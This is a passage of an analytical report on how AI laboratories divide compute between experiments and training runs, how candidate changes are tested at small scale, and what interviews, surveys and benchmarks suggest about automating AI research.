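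Google replied that a rigorous process directs compute to its most important priorities and balances the needs of current users against long-term research. This is consistent with the former employees' accounts, since they object to the priorities the company chose. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the description of his company. He said most of OpenAI's compute and investment goes to long-term, foundational research, including hundreds of "bottom-up" projects.

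The leaked figures for 2024 partly support Chen, because research and training took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending. But they do not separate long-term research from preparation for the next model. The number of projects also reveals little about how much compute long-term research receives, since 300 projects with 0.01% each would use only 3%. Chen and his critics could both be right if most of the long-term research concerns language models.

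Several of the former employees now run start-ups that compete with their old employers for staff, so they benefit from describing large companies as slow. The former employees know that their own requests failed, but may not know how good the winning proposals were. Selection also skews their accounts. Antonoglou's bet on reinforcement learning looks good now that laboratories use it to train reasoning models, but people whose rejected ideas later failed have less reason to tell a reporter, and people who got the compute they wanted had less reason to leave.

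Still, the two newspapers interviewed people from different companies, who gave similar accounts of compute going first to the flagship model. The Irish Times' report draws on ten current and former employees, so it does not rely only on people who left. The testimony is good evidence of how these companies divide compute, but weak evidence that dividing it differently would have produced faster progress.

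### Can a small laboratory keep up?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small, talented team beating a large budget. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training. A speculative figure for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, is ten times as high, yet R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Despite having less compute, DeepSeek has also produced ideas that others want, such as its memory-saving form of attention.

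But R1 had the advantage of following OpenAI's o1, which had shown that a reasoning model was possible. Several laboratories built one within months of o1's release. Similarly, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. These cases show that a small group can rebuild an invention quickly, but not how long the same group would have taken to invent it.

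A laboratory can also learn from a rival's model by training on its outputs, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these could have supplied as many as 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to another model.

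Distillation works better for some abilities than others. A small, 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen language model scored 92.8% on a mathematics test after training on R1's outputs, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but not close it.

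Because laboratories copy each other's improvements, it is hard for outsiders to tell how much a bigger team contributes. Suppose a laboratory of 200 people finds two improvements a year and copies eight, while one of 2,000 finds eight and copies two. Both gain ten, so someone comparing their progress would conclude that the extra 1,800 people added nothing, even though the larger laboratory made four times as many discoveries. If every laboratory cut its staff to 200, there would be far less for any of them to copy.

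But copying has not removed the need for experiments. If it had, companies behind the frontier should spend most of their research compute on final training runs, because they would already know what works. MiniMax and Z.ai both spend most of theirs on other things. MiniMax's share for final training runs is higher than OpenAI's, as we would expect if copying replaced some experiments, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

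Many of the biggest advances came from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with size. It concludes that smaller laboratories probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The large companies also had more staff and could pay more for talent, so their record does not show which of these advantages made the difference.

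In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for "talent density", a high proportion of exceptional people rather than a large staff, and the company had slowed its hiring, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles. Anthropic's headcount has since grown more than fivefold. This does not refute Amodei's argument about research teams, because some of the new staff presumably serve customers, who now bring in 86 times as much revenue per quarter. But Anthropic's recent progress is no longer an example of what a small company can do.

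## Technical reports: how a candidate change is tested before a full training run

Most of the research compute in the company accounts went to work other than final training runs. Technical reports, in which laboratories explain how they built a model, describe some of that work. Much of it consists of ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a model or its training and keep everything else the same. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 such reports, cites as an early example BERT, a language model whose makers removed parts of its training objective one at a time.

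### From a hundred ideas to one training run

A laboratory with 100 candidate changes can try all of them in very small runs, test the best in larger runs, and test only a couple near frontier scale before deciding which to include.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Size of each test | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny runs | 100 | 0.1% of a full run | 10% of a full run |
| Larger runs | 10 | 1% | 10% |
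| Near-frontier runs | 2 | 10% | 20% |

The three stages together cost 40% as much as one full run, while testing everything at full size would cost as much as 100 full runs. If a full run costs $100 million, that is $40 million instead of $10 billion.

A simple version of this procedure is known in computer science as successive halving. The algorithm gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each of the rest, and repeats. If 64 candidates start with one unit each, every round uses 64 units, and six rounds use 384. Giving all 64 candidates the last round's budget of 32 units would use 2,048. The first two stages in the table follow the same rule, with a factor of ten instead of two.

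Successive halving usually keeps training the same model for longer, whereas a laboratory has to train a new, larger model at each stage. The best idea in a small model may not be the best in a large one, and an idea that fails the first test is dropped. If a good idea has an 80% chance of passing each of the three stages, it has a 51% chance of passing them all. A laboratory would usually accept that loss, since testing more ideas in larger models is so expensive.

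The compute savings shrink if AI agents supply ten times as many ideas. Testing 1,000 ideas, each with 0.1% of a full run's compute, would use as much compute as the full run. To keep the first stage's total compute unchanged, the laboratory would have to shrink each test to 0.01%, so the extra ideas help only if such small tests can still identify good ones.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

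The most common way to extrapolate is to fit a scaling law to the results of the small runs:

loss = A ÷ C^α + E

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is training compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. A and α differ between training recipes, so researchers train several small models with each recipe and fit a curve to each set. They then compare the curves at the full run's compute.

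Suppose recipe A's loss is 1.00 above the floor in the smallest test, and this gap shrinks by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Recipe B's gap starts at 1.05 but shrinks by 12%. B overtakes A at about 150 times the compute, and at 1,000 times its gap is about 2% smaller than A's. If noise led the laboratory to estimate B's rate at 11% instead of 12%, it would wrongly choose A for a run of that size.

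Errors like this have affected the whole field. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 2020 scaling law, which implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. A 2022 study found that model size and data should grow equally. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 budgets, a developer who followed the 2020 law would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, though they do not know how many developers followed it.

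In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how far a model's parameters move at each step, at several model sizes and fitted a smooth curve through the best values. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, from NVIDIA, instead scales each optimiser's updates to the same typical size, so that a learning rate chosen for one optimiser will suit another.

A fair test also gives both recipes the same compute. If a change lowers the loss after 10,000 steps but makes each step use 30% more compute, the old recipe should get 13,000 steps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calls the resulting improvement in efficiency a compute-equivalent gain.

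Some choices have too many options to test each one, even with the smallest models. Ten sources of training data, mixed in steps of 10%, allow 92,378 different mixtures. Researchers can train small models on a random sample of mixtures, fit a function that predicts the score of any mixture, and test the mixture with the best predicted score.

### How often a small test picks the right dataset

A laboratory that chooses an option from small tests rarely learns how the rejected options would have performed at full size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the model's starting values and the order of its data, so runs with different seeds show how much of a result is luck. The 1,050 models took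 about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost perhaps $1.2 million to $2.5 million to rent at $1.50 to $3 an hour.

They then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, based on the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With models of 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the large ones, this was true for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% expected from a coin toss. If the scores follow a bell curve, 80% agreement corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.8 between the small and large results.

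This is encouraging for staged testing, but the average includes easy comparisons between a good dataset and a poor one. A laboratory mostly needs to choose between the best few, where the differences are smaller and mistakes presumably more common. The increase in compute was also only about 44-fold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 took roughly 4,000 times as much compute as the biggest models in the study, and rankings could change considerably over that range.

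Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. Ranking at one size can never predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, and the fitted curves often crossed. But real crossings are hard to distinguish from noise, and fitting a scaling law requires estimating a slope from noisy points.

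Noise was substantial even in the largest models. On most of the benchmarks, scores for some datasets varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If one dataset is truly 1 point better than another and the noise is that large, the worse one will score higher 36% of the time in a single run of each. Three runs of each reduce this to 27%, and about 22 runs of each would reduce it to 5%.

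Improving the measurement can take less compute than adding runs. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so counting correct answers barely separates the datasets. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets the answer right. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the share of correct decisions from little better than chance to about 80%. With this kind of measurement, tests using 0.01% of the target compute could identify the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks.

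So a laboratory with ten times as many proposals might be able to screen them all without more chips, at least if the proposals concern data and can be tested on such a benchmark. The method failed on two mathematics benchmarks, where results from small models did not predict which dataset would give more correct answers.

### What the makers of SmolLM3 and Kimi K2 tested

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a team built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The company's rule was to change nothing without first testing that the change helped. A change passed if it improved the model, or if it saved memory or time without doing much harm. The team tested one change at a time and added each one that passed to the baseline for the next test.

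Hugging Face tested most changes to the architecture of its SmolLM3 model by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. One such test took a day and a half on eight H100 chips, about 0.1% of the chip time of the main run. For some decisions, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 0.9% of the full data. *SmolLM3* describes one of these larger tests, which compared standard attention with a version that stores less information about earlier text. The version that stores less did equally well, so the team adopted it.

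| Work on SmolLM3 | H100 hours | Relative to the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 | 100% |
| Ablations | 115,200 | 42% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 17% |

The more than 100 ablations together therefore used almost the same share of a full run's compute as the three-stage example. The main run still took 63% of the total, far above the tenth that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI. The share is higher partly because the SmolLM3 figures cover only one model, built mostly from proven parts.

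The small-scale tests did not reveal a problem that forced the team to restart the main run after 1 trillion tokens. The first 9% of the run in effect served as the near-frontier test.

The Kimi K2 team had to work with much smaller proxies. K2 has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. According to Hugging Face, the team ran some ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters that used half a billion for each token. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token to only a few of its many small networks, called experts. The team used scaling laws to decide how many experts to include. A secondary summary of the technical report, *kimi K2*, says that using one expert in 48 instead of one in eight reached the same loss with 41% less training compute.

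According to the same summary, the team decided against doubling the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that look up earlier text. Although doubling them reduced the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%, the finished model required up to 83% more compute to run.

When the Kimi team tested its chosen optimiser, Muon, on larger models, some scores inside the attention mechanism grew out of control. The team reports that this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. Instead of dropping Muon, it added a method that limits the weights behind those scores. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, says that the full run then got through 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

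### Gains that shrink or grow with scale

Some changes help less as models grow. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimisers and compared them in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. On a $100 million run, the first speedup would save $29 million and the second $9 million. The advantage may persist in larger models, since Muon also outperformed AdamW in the NVIDIA team's much larger tests. Its lead there was clearest when each training step used a very large batch of text, up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse.

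Other changes look modest in small models but become important in larger ones. Suppose one idea doubles efficiency at every scale. Another improves it by a factor of 1.5 in a test using a thousandth of the full run's compute, and that factor is multiplied by 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. The second idea would improve efficiency about sixfold in the full run, but the small test would rank it below the first.

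The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to have grown with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017. Most later refinements of the transformer gave the same modest benefit at every size they tested.

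*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even after adding other studies' estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data. At 2023 budgets, their total rises to about 3,360-fold. Two changes, the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

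Measured progress can therefore continue even when nobody invents anything. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer on growing budgets, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not compared with an ordinary transformer. Statistical estimates that credit all measured efficiency gains to researchers may overstate what additional researchers contribute, because some of the gains came from larger budgets.

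The figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. If it was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the total a lot, and the LSTM might have done better with more tuning. When the authors varied the gap between the slopes by 25%, the two big changes still made up most of the total, so their importance is more certain than the figure of 3,360.

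Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a laboratory may need a lot of compute both to discover an important improvement and to benefit from it. They suggest that some algorithms might do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Hugging Face, by contrast, advises that a team can confidently reject anything that hurts a small model. That is sensible for a team with 100 tests and a three-month schedule, but a laboratory that always followed this advice would miss any algorithm that hurts small models but improves large ones.

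Yet Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper slope using only tiny models. A laboratory could likewise test each promising idea at several small sizes and look for gains that grow with size. This should work best for large differences, such as that between the transformer and the LSTM. The failure of scaling laws in DataDecide suggests that noise would often hide the trend for smaller differences, such as those between datasets.

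### Combining changes and meeting the deadline

Improvements that work separately may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested and got 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. A laboratory that combined its researchers' individual gains this way would greatly overestimate its progress. More researchers could make this worse by finding more improvements that fix the same weakness.

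Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten changes allow 1,024 of them. Hugging Face's method of adding each success to the baseline catches many overlaps, but the team must test changes in sequence. If each test takes two days, ten changes take at least twenty days, however many people are available. Testing all ten in parallel is faster but requires another round of tests to see how they work together. In the model card for Kimi K3, K2's successor, Kimi gives only a combined figure, claiming that the new architecture is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

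A change to the architecture must also be ready before the main run starts, because making it later usually means starting again. A laboratory can still adjust the data during the run, and the SmolLM3 team kept running ablations for the later stages of training. If a laboratory begins a large run every six months, an architectural idea that passes its last test at a random time waits three months on average for the next one. Extra researchers do not shorten that average wait, though they may get an idea ready for an earlier run.

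Hugging Face therefore advises teams to train a new model every two or three months, and thinks the teams that train most often improve fastest. It also estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. That estimate is for a known recipe, so it is weak evidence of how many people it takes to find a better one. But it does suggest that laboratories don't need thousands of researchers to run the main training job.

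### How Sholto Douglas described the process at DeepMind

Closed laboratories reveal much less about their tests. One of the better accounts is a conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), in which Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, described a cycle of having an idea, testing it at successively larger scales and working out what went wrong. He had worked mainly on making models run efficiently, with some work on pretraining, so he knew part of this process firsthand.

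Douglas said researchers had long lists of ideas and found it hard to choose which to pursue on imperfect evidence. A trend across small runs might not continue in larger ones, and a change that helped small models could hurt large ones, so researchers had to rely partly on intuition.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why a laboratory short of compute for experiments would use so much of it on large runs. Douglas answered that large runs also produce information that small ones cannot. He said a team that kept improving small models might end up with methods that would never work at full size, so it had to keep testing its best recipe at close to frontier scale. Experiments and final training runs are therefore less distinct, because each large run also tests the methods for the next.

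He guessed that with ten times the compute, the Gemini program would progress about five times as fast. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but a fivefold gain from a tenfold increase implies about 0.7. Either figure would make compute very valuable, though both rest on one researcher's quick guess about one program.

Douglas doubted that more engineers would help as much. If engineering were the main limit, he asked, "why can't we scale our current research teams better?" Google had plenty of talented programmers, but he thought compute and taste limited the work more, and that sharing a codebase among many people slowed everyone down. He still expected AI coding help to speed up research considerably. Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his team did need more engineers. The benefit of extra staff can therefore differ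 a lot between teams, even within one laboratory.

Published results leave out most of the failures Douglas described. He mentioned OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which a smooth curve fitted to smaller runs predicted the final model's performance. Patel suggested that behind every such curve there were runs whose progress had flattened out, and Douglas agreed. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. *K2-Horizon* reports that even companies that let anyone download their models rarely release the data and decisions behind them. Outsiders therefore do not know how many ideas a leading laboratory tests for each one it adopts, or how often its small tests have been misleading.

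## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

People who run experiments know about the failed tests and long queues that published reports leave out. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. Two came from open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen found them through their publications, existing contacts and referrals.

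Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, though these took little time. All eight said that writing and debugging code took a lot of time. Those who ran large experiments also described scheduling jobs on the chips as a significant challenge, while those who ran small ones barely mentioned it.

The time researchers spend on a task is a poor guide to how much that task limits research. If planning takes 5% of a project and coding takes 60%, automating the coding frees far more time than automating the planning, but a bad plan can waste the whole project.

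Owen asked what would happen if an AI agent could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing a model's attention mechanism with a sparser version and testing the result. Five people expected this to speed up research significantly. One said it would automate work that takes up 60% of their time, which would let them do 2.5 times as much. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. Saving three days out of sixty, for example, would raise output by only about 5%.

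The sceptics doubted that such an agent would help much even if it worked. One argued that researchers have to write new code themselves so that they can remember their decisions when something goes wrong later. Another said that if an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. This matters more in a laboratory short of compute, because the experiment has used some of it without showing whether the idea works.

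Two participants predicted that over the following five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research. One participant thought a productivity gain of 20% to 50% from assistants was pretty optimistic. All eight thought automation would mainly affect implementation rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results.

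### What 900 times the labour might achieve

In March 2024, a few months before Owen's report, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading companies to consider their more extreme scenario, with 900 times the research labour. The AI copies of each employee would have their own chips, so they would not take compute from experiments. The interviewers asked how long several years of normal progress would take in this scenario.

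| Researcher | Normal progress and time needed | Speedup | Effect of better experiment design on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2, 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times | Less than fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3, 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10 times, then about 3 | 2 to 5 times |
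| 5 | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 | 10% to 15% faster |

Forethought summarises the answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. If a single elasticity applied across the whole 900-fold increase, it would be between about 0.1 and 0.44. Every researcher expected additional labour to help, but with steeply diminishing returns.

The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months and the next seven years' worth to take about three years. We would expect this slowdown if the copies quickly used up the improvements that need little compute. Researchers 1 and 5 expected progress to speed up over time. One interviewee thought a new paradigm comparable to the transformer would probably arrive within ten years and give abundant researchers more to explore.

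Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for compute. Small experiments, however, usually took longer to code than to run. Abundant labour would allow many more small experiments, but several methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which helped GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

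One researcher also worried that the AI copies might "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code. Another thought a company of AI workers could fix the poor communication and misdirected effort of human organisations, but suspected that most progress came from exceptional experiments that somebody would run anyway.

Opinions on research taste were just as divided. One interviewee thought many people already chose experiments well and that noisy data limited how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, and that the copies would pick more of those. In terms of the theory of selection, they disagreed about whether the value of experiments has a thin or a heavy tail.

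The estimates are too inconsistent to use as measurements. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of people and chips could by itself speed up a project 10 to 100 times, but conservatively estimated a speedup of 8 to 11 times for the whole scenario. Researcher 5's estimates for fewer bugs, better design, smaller tests and better allocation multiply to a speedup of at most 1.5 times, so most of the expected speedup must come from something else. Forethought recruited all five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they are most representative of researchers who expect relatively fast progress.

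### Which expectations events have overtaken

Both sets of interviews took place before OpenAI released its first reasoning model later in 2024. Owen's two most optimistic interviewees seem to have been the most accurate about coding. AI systems now write most of Anthropic's code, and Prime Intellect's agents ran their own experiments in the training contest.

The five-year forecast of modest gains from coding assistants looks too low, though it is uncertain by how much. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May 2026, the median respondent said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The lower figure is within the range that Owen's sceptic called optimistic, but respondents reported it less than two years after the forecast.

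When Forethought published its interviews in March 2025, AI had not surpassed experts on research coding tasks lasting eight hours, it noted. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still usually fail at complex debugging. Owen's interviewees had expected debugging to be among the easier tasks to automate, although three warned that bugs without an error message would be harder.

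Three of Owen's interviewees had also suggested that laboratories might keep spare compute for experiments and larger models instead of using it for agents. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not disclose the share itself. Growth on that scale would affect experiments if the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, but hardly at all if it rose from 0.01% to 1%.

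The expectation that planning and judgement would be harder to automate has held up better, since most models tested on ranking research proposals did little better than chance. Nothing has refuted the view that experiment compute would limit a fully automated laboratory, but it remains an informed guess because no laboratory has had 900 times the labour.

### How much better are the best researchers?

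*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model in which the speed of progress depends partly on differences in research taste, which includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from results. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

If all researchers picked one experiment from the same list, even a perfect judge could be worth 3.7 times the median researcher only if the median researcher's forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 or less with the experiments' true values. The 3.7 figure is easier to believe if the best researchers also think of better experiments and learn more from each one.

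The modellers say they based only some of their parameter values on data and guessed the rest intuitively. For research taste, one of them cited a survey with 12 respondents but said readers should take it with "a huge grain of salt". The survey compared top researchers with those at the median and those at the 90th percentile. Its results fit a pattern in which each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies a researcher's value by about the same factor. With the 3.7 figure, that factor is about 1.5, and someone at the 90th percentile is worth about 1.7 times the median.

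The modellers checked the pattern by comparing the gain per step among the top tenth with the gain per step over the whole upper half. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect fit. The ratio was 1.01 if respondents were picturing a pool of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they were picturing 100. This supports the assumed shape within the human range, but it is little evidence on whether 3.7 is right, because few respondents can have watched a median and a top researcher use the same chips on the same problem.

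A commenter on the post objected that the model treats a laboratory's taste as the average across its researchers, although the best ones often set directions for everyone else. In a laboratory of 1,000 people who fit the model's assumptions, replacing the best researcher with a median one lowers average taste by only about 0.25%. If that researcher instead chose half of the laboratory's experiments, the same replacement would lower the value of the average experiment by more than half.

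One of the modellers agreed that the average was a simplification. They had meant to try another way of combining researchers but ran out of time, and an accurate version would have to track how much compute each person controls. The objection seems right about the direction of the error, but the size of the error is less clear because a director who reads hundreds of proposals cannot judge each one as carefully as her own.

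### Why staff surveys are hard to interpret

Laboratories also ask their own staff how much AI helps. In a February 2026 risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. By its own account, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without other evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

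One objection was that the sample was small. Even if all 15 people in a survey say that a model cannot replace a researcher, up to 18% of a large workforce could think that it can, at 95% confidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters more in a small sample.

METR wanted more detailed answer options and different framing. Someone working a tenth faster and someone working three times as fast would both answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about full replacement, so a laboratory could miss a large acceleration. METR similarly said that Anthropic's wider argument overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before full automation.

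Surveying more researchers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct any mistake that most of them share. The AI Futures modellers cite an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but they also cite a METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI helped them.

In its own May 2026 survey, METR asked about speed and value separately to reduce one source of error. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, well above the reported gain in value. For example, AI can quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

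Suppose a researcher now does 120 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, so she is three times as fast. If half of that work is extras worth a tenth as much per hour as her main work, she produces only 1.65 times as much value as before. METR thinks people tend to answer in terms of speed even when a survey is meant to measure value.

### Twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both

It would be better to ask about the laboratory's progress than about the respondent's own productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives three such questions for managers: what multiple of its current rate of progress would the laboratory reach with twice the researchers (A), twice the compute (B), or both (C)? The three answers are enough to work out the main terms in the formula that combines labour and compute.

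The answer to C gives the returns to scale. If doubling both inputs multiplies progress by 2^λ, a manager's answer of 2 implies that λ is 1, and an answer of 1.5 implies that it is about 0.6.

Comparing the product of A and B with C shows whether labour and compute can replace each other. If the product equals C, the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. A larger product implies that the two inputs are substitutes, because adding either alone achieves much of what adding both would. A smaller product implies that they are complements, because each is more useful when the other grows too.

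A manager might answer 1.10 for doubling researchers, 1.40 for doubling compute and 1.54 for doubling both. The product of the first two equals the third, so σ is 1. Returns to scale are about 0.62, and compute accounts for 78% of the effect of doubling both. This share can be checked against the laboratory's research budget, because compute should also make up about 78% of spending if the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix. If compute were only 40% of the budget, either the manager would be wrong or the laboratory would be buying too few chips.

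Doubling is too small a change to give a good estimate of σ. The table shows truthful answers when labour and compute have equal weight and λ is 0.6.

| σ | Double one input | Double both | Ten times one input | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.58 | 1.26 | 1.52 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

If asked about doubling the input, a manager would have to tell a 19% gain from a 26% gain to separate clear complements from strong substitutes, and hardly anyone could. The differences are easy to see with a tenfold increase, but managers' answers would be closer to speculation, because they have some experience of teams that doubled and none of a team that grew tenfold without more chips. It would make sense to ask about both increases and check whether the answers are consistent.

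Averaging the answers can also mislead. For example, one team might be so short of chips that doubling its compute would double its progress, while adding people would do nothing. Another might be short of people, so that only hiring would help, and doubling its staff would double its progress. Doubling both inputs would also double each team's progress. The average answers are then 1.5 for compute, 1.5 for people and 2 for both. Because 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25, which is more than 2, labour and compute look like good substitutes even though neither team can replace one with the other. Analysts should therefore apply the test to each team separately.

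The questions should also tell managers whether the new researchers are already trained and as able as the current staff, whether progress means algorithmic efficiency or something else, and whether the largest training run stays the same size. A manager who assumes that doubling the compute also doubles the size of the largest training run will expect the laboratory to run no more near-frontier experiments than before, and so will underestimate how useful extra compute is.

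## Controlled tests of judging ideas and of adding AI agents

A manager's guess about what extra researchers would achieve is hard to check, but experimenters can test parts of it. They can show people and AI models pairs of research ideas and count how often each picks the better one. They can also give AI agents a research problem and compare the results with human work. These tests use small problems and small teams, so they are better evidence of what AI systems can do than of how fast a whole laboratory would move.

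### How often experienced researchers agree

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, introduced the Anthropic benchmark on which nearly all models were close to chance. For the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

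Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other discussion, so partners could not raise their agreement score by persuading each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
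| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Random guesses would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not make the researchers agree more overall, but it seems to have made their confidence more informative. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Transcripts of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In about a third of cases, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, all of which a conversation can fix. In another 44%, the researchers expected different results or weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. Running the experiment could settle only the disagreements about results.

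For the benchmark, the team kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that experienced researchers are right about these pairs 77% of the time. That figure applies to clear cases. A laboratory choosing among its best few proposals must also compare proposals when its staff are unsure, and on such pairs the researchers agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance.

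The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs usually gives a score between 40% and 60%, and only the top scorer, Anthropic's Fable 5, was narrowly above that range. Its score could also be luck, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be at least a one-in-three chance that one of them did as well.

Fable 5 improved with more thinking time, which is better evidence of some real ability. It scored 48% at the lowest effort setting and 60% at the highest, and it improved from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it saw one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. A 12-point gain is only about 11 pairs, but if it is real, a laboratory could get better judgement by using more compute.

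Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but that is only about three more correct answers out of 18.

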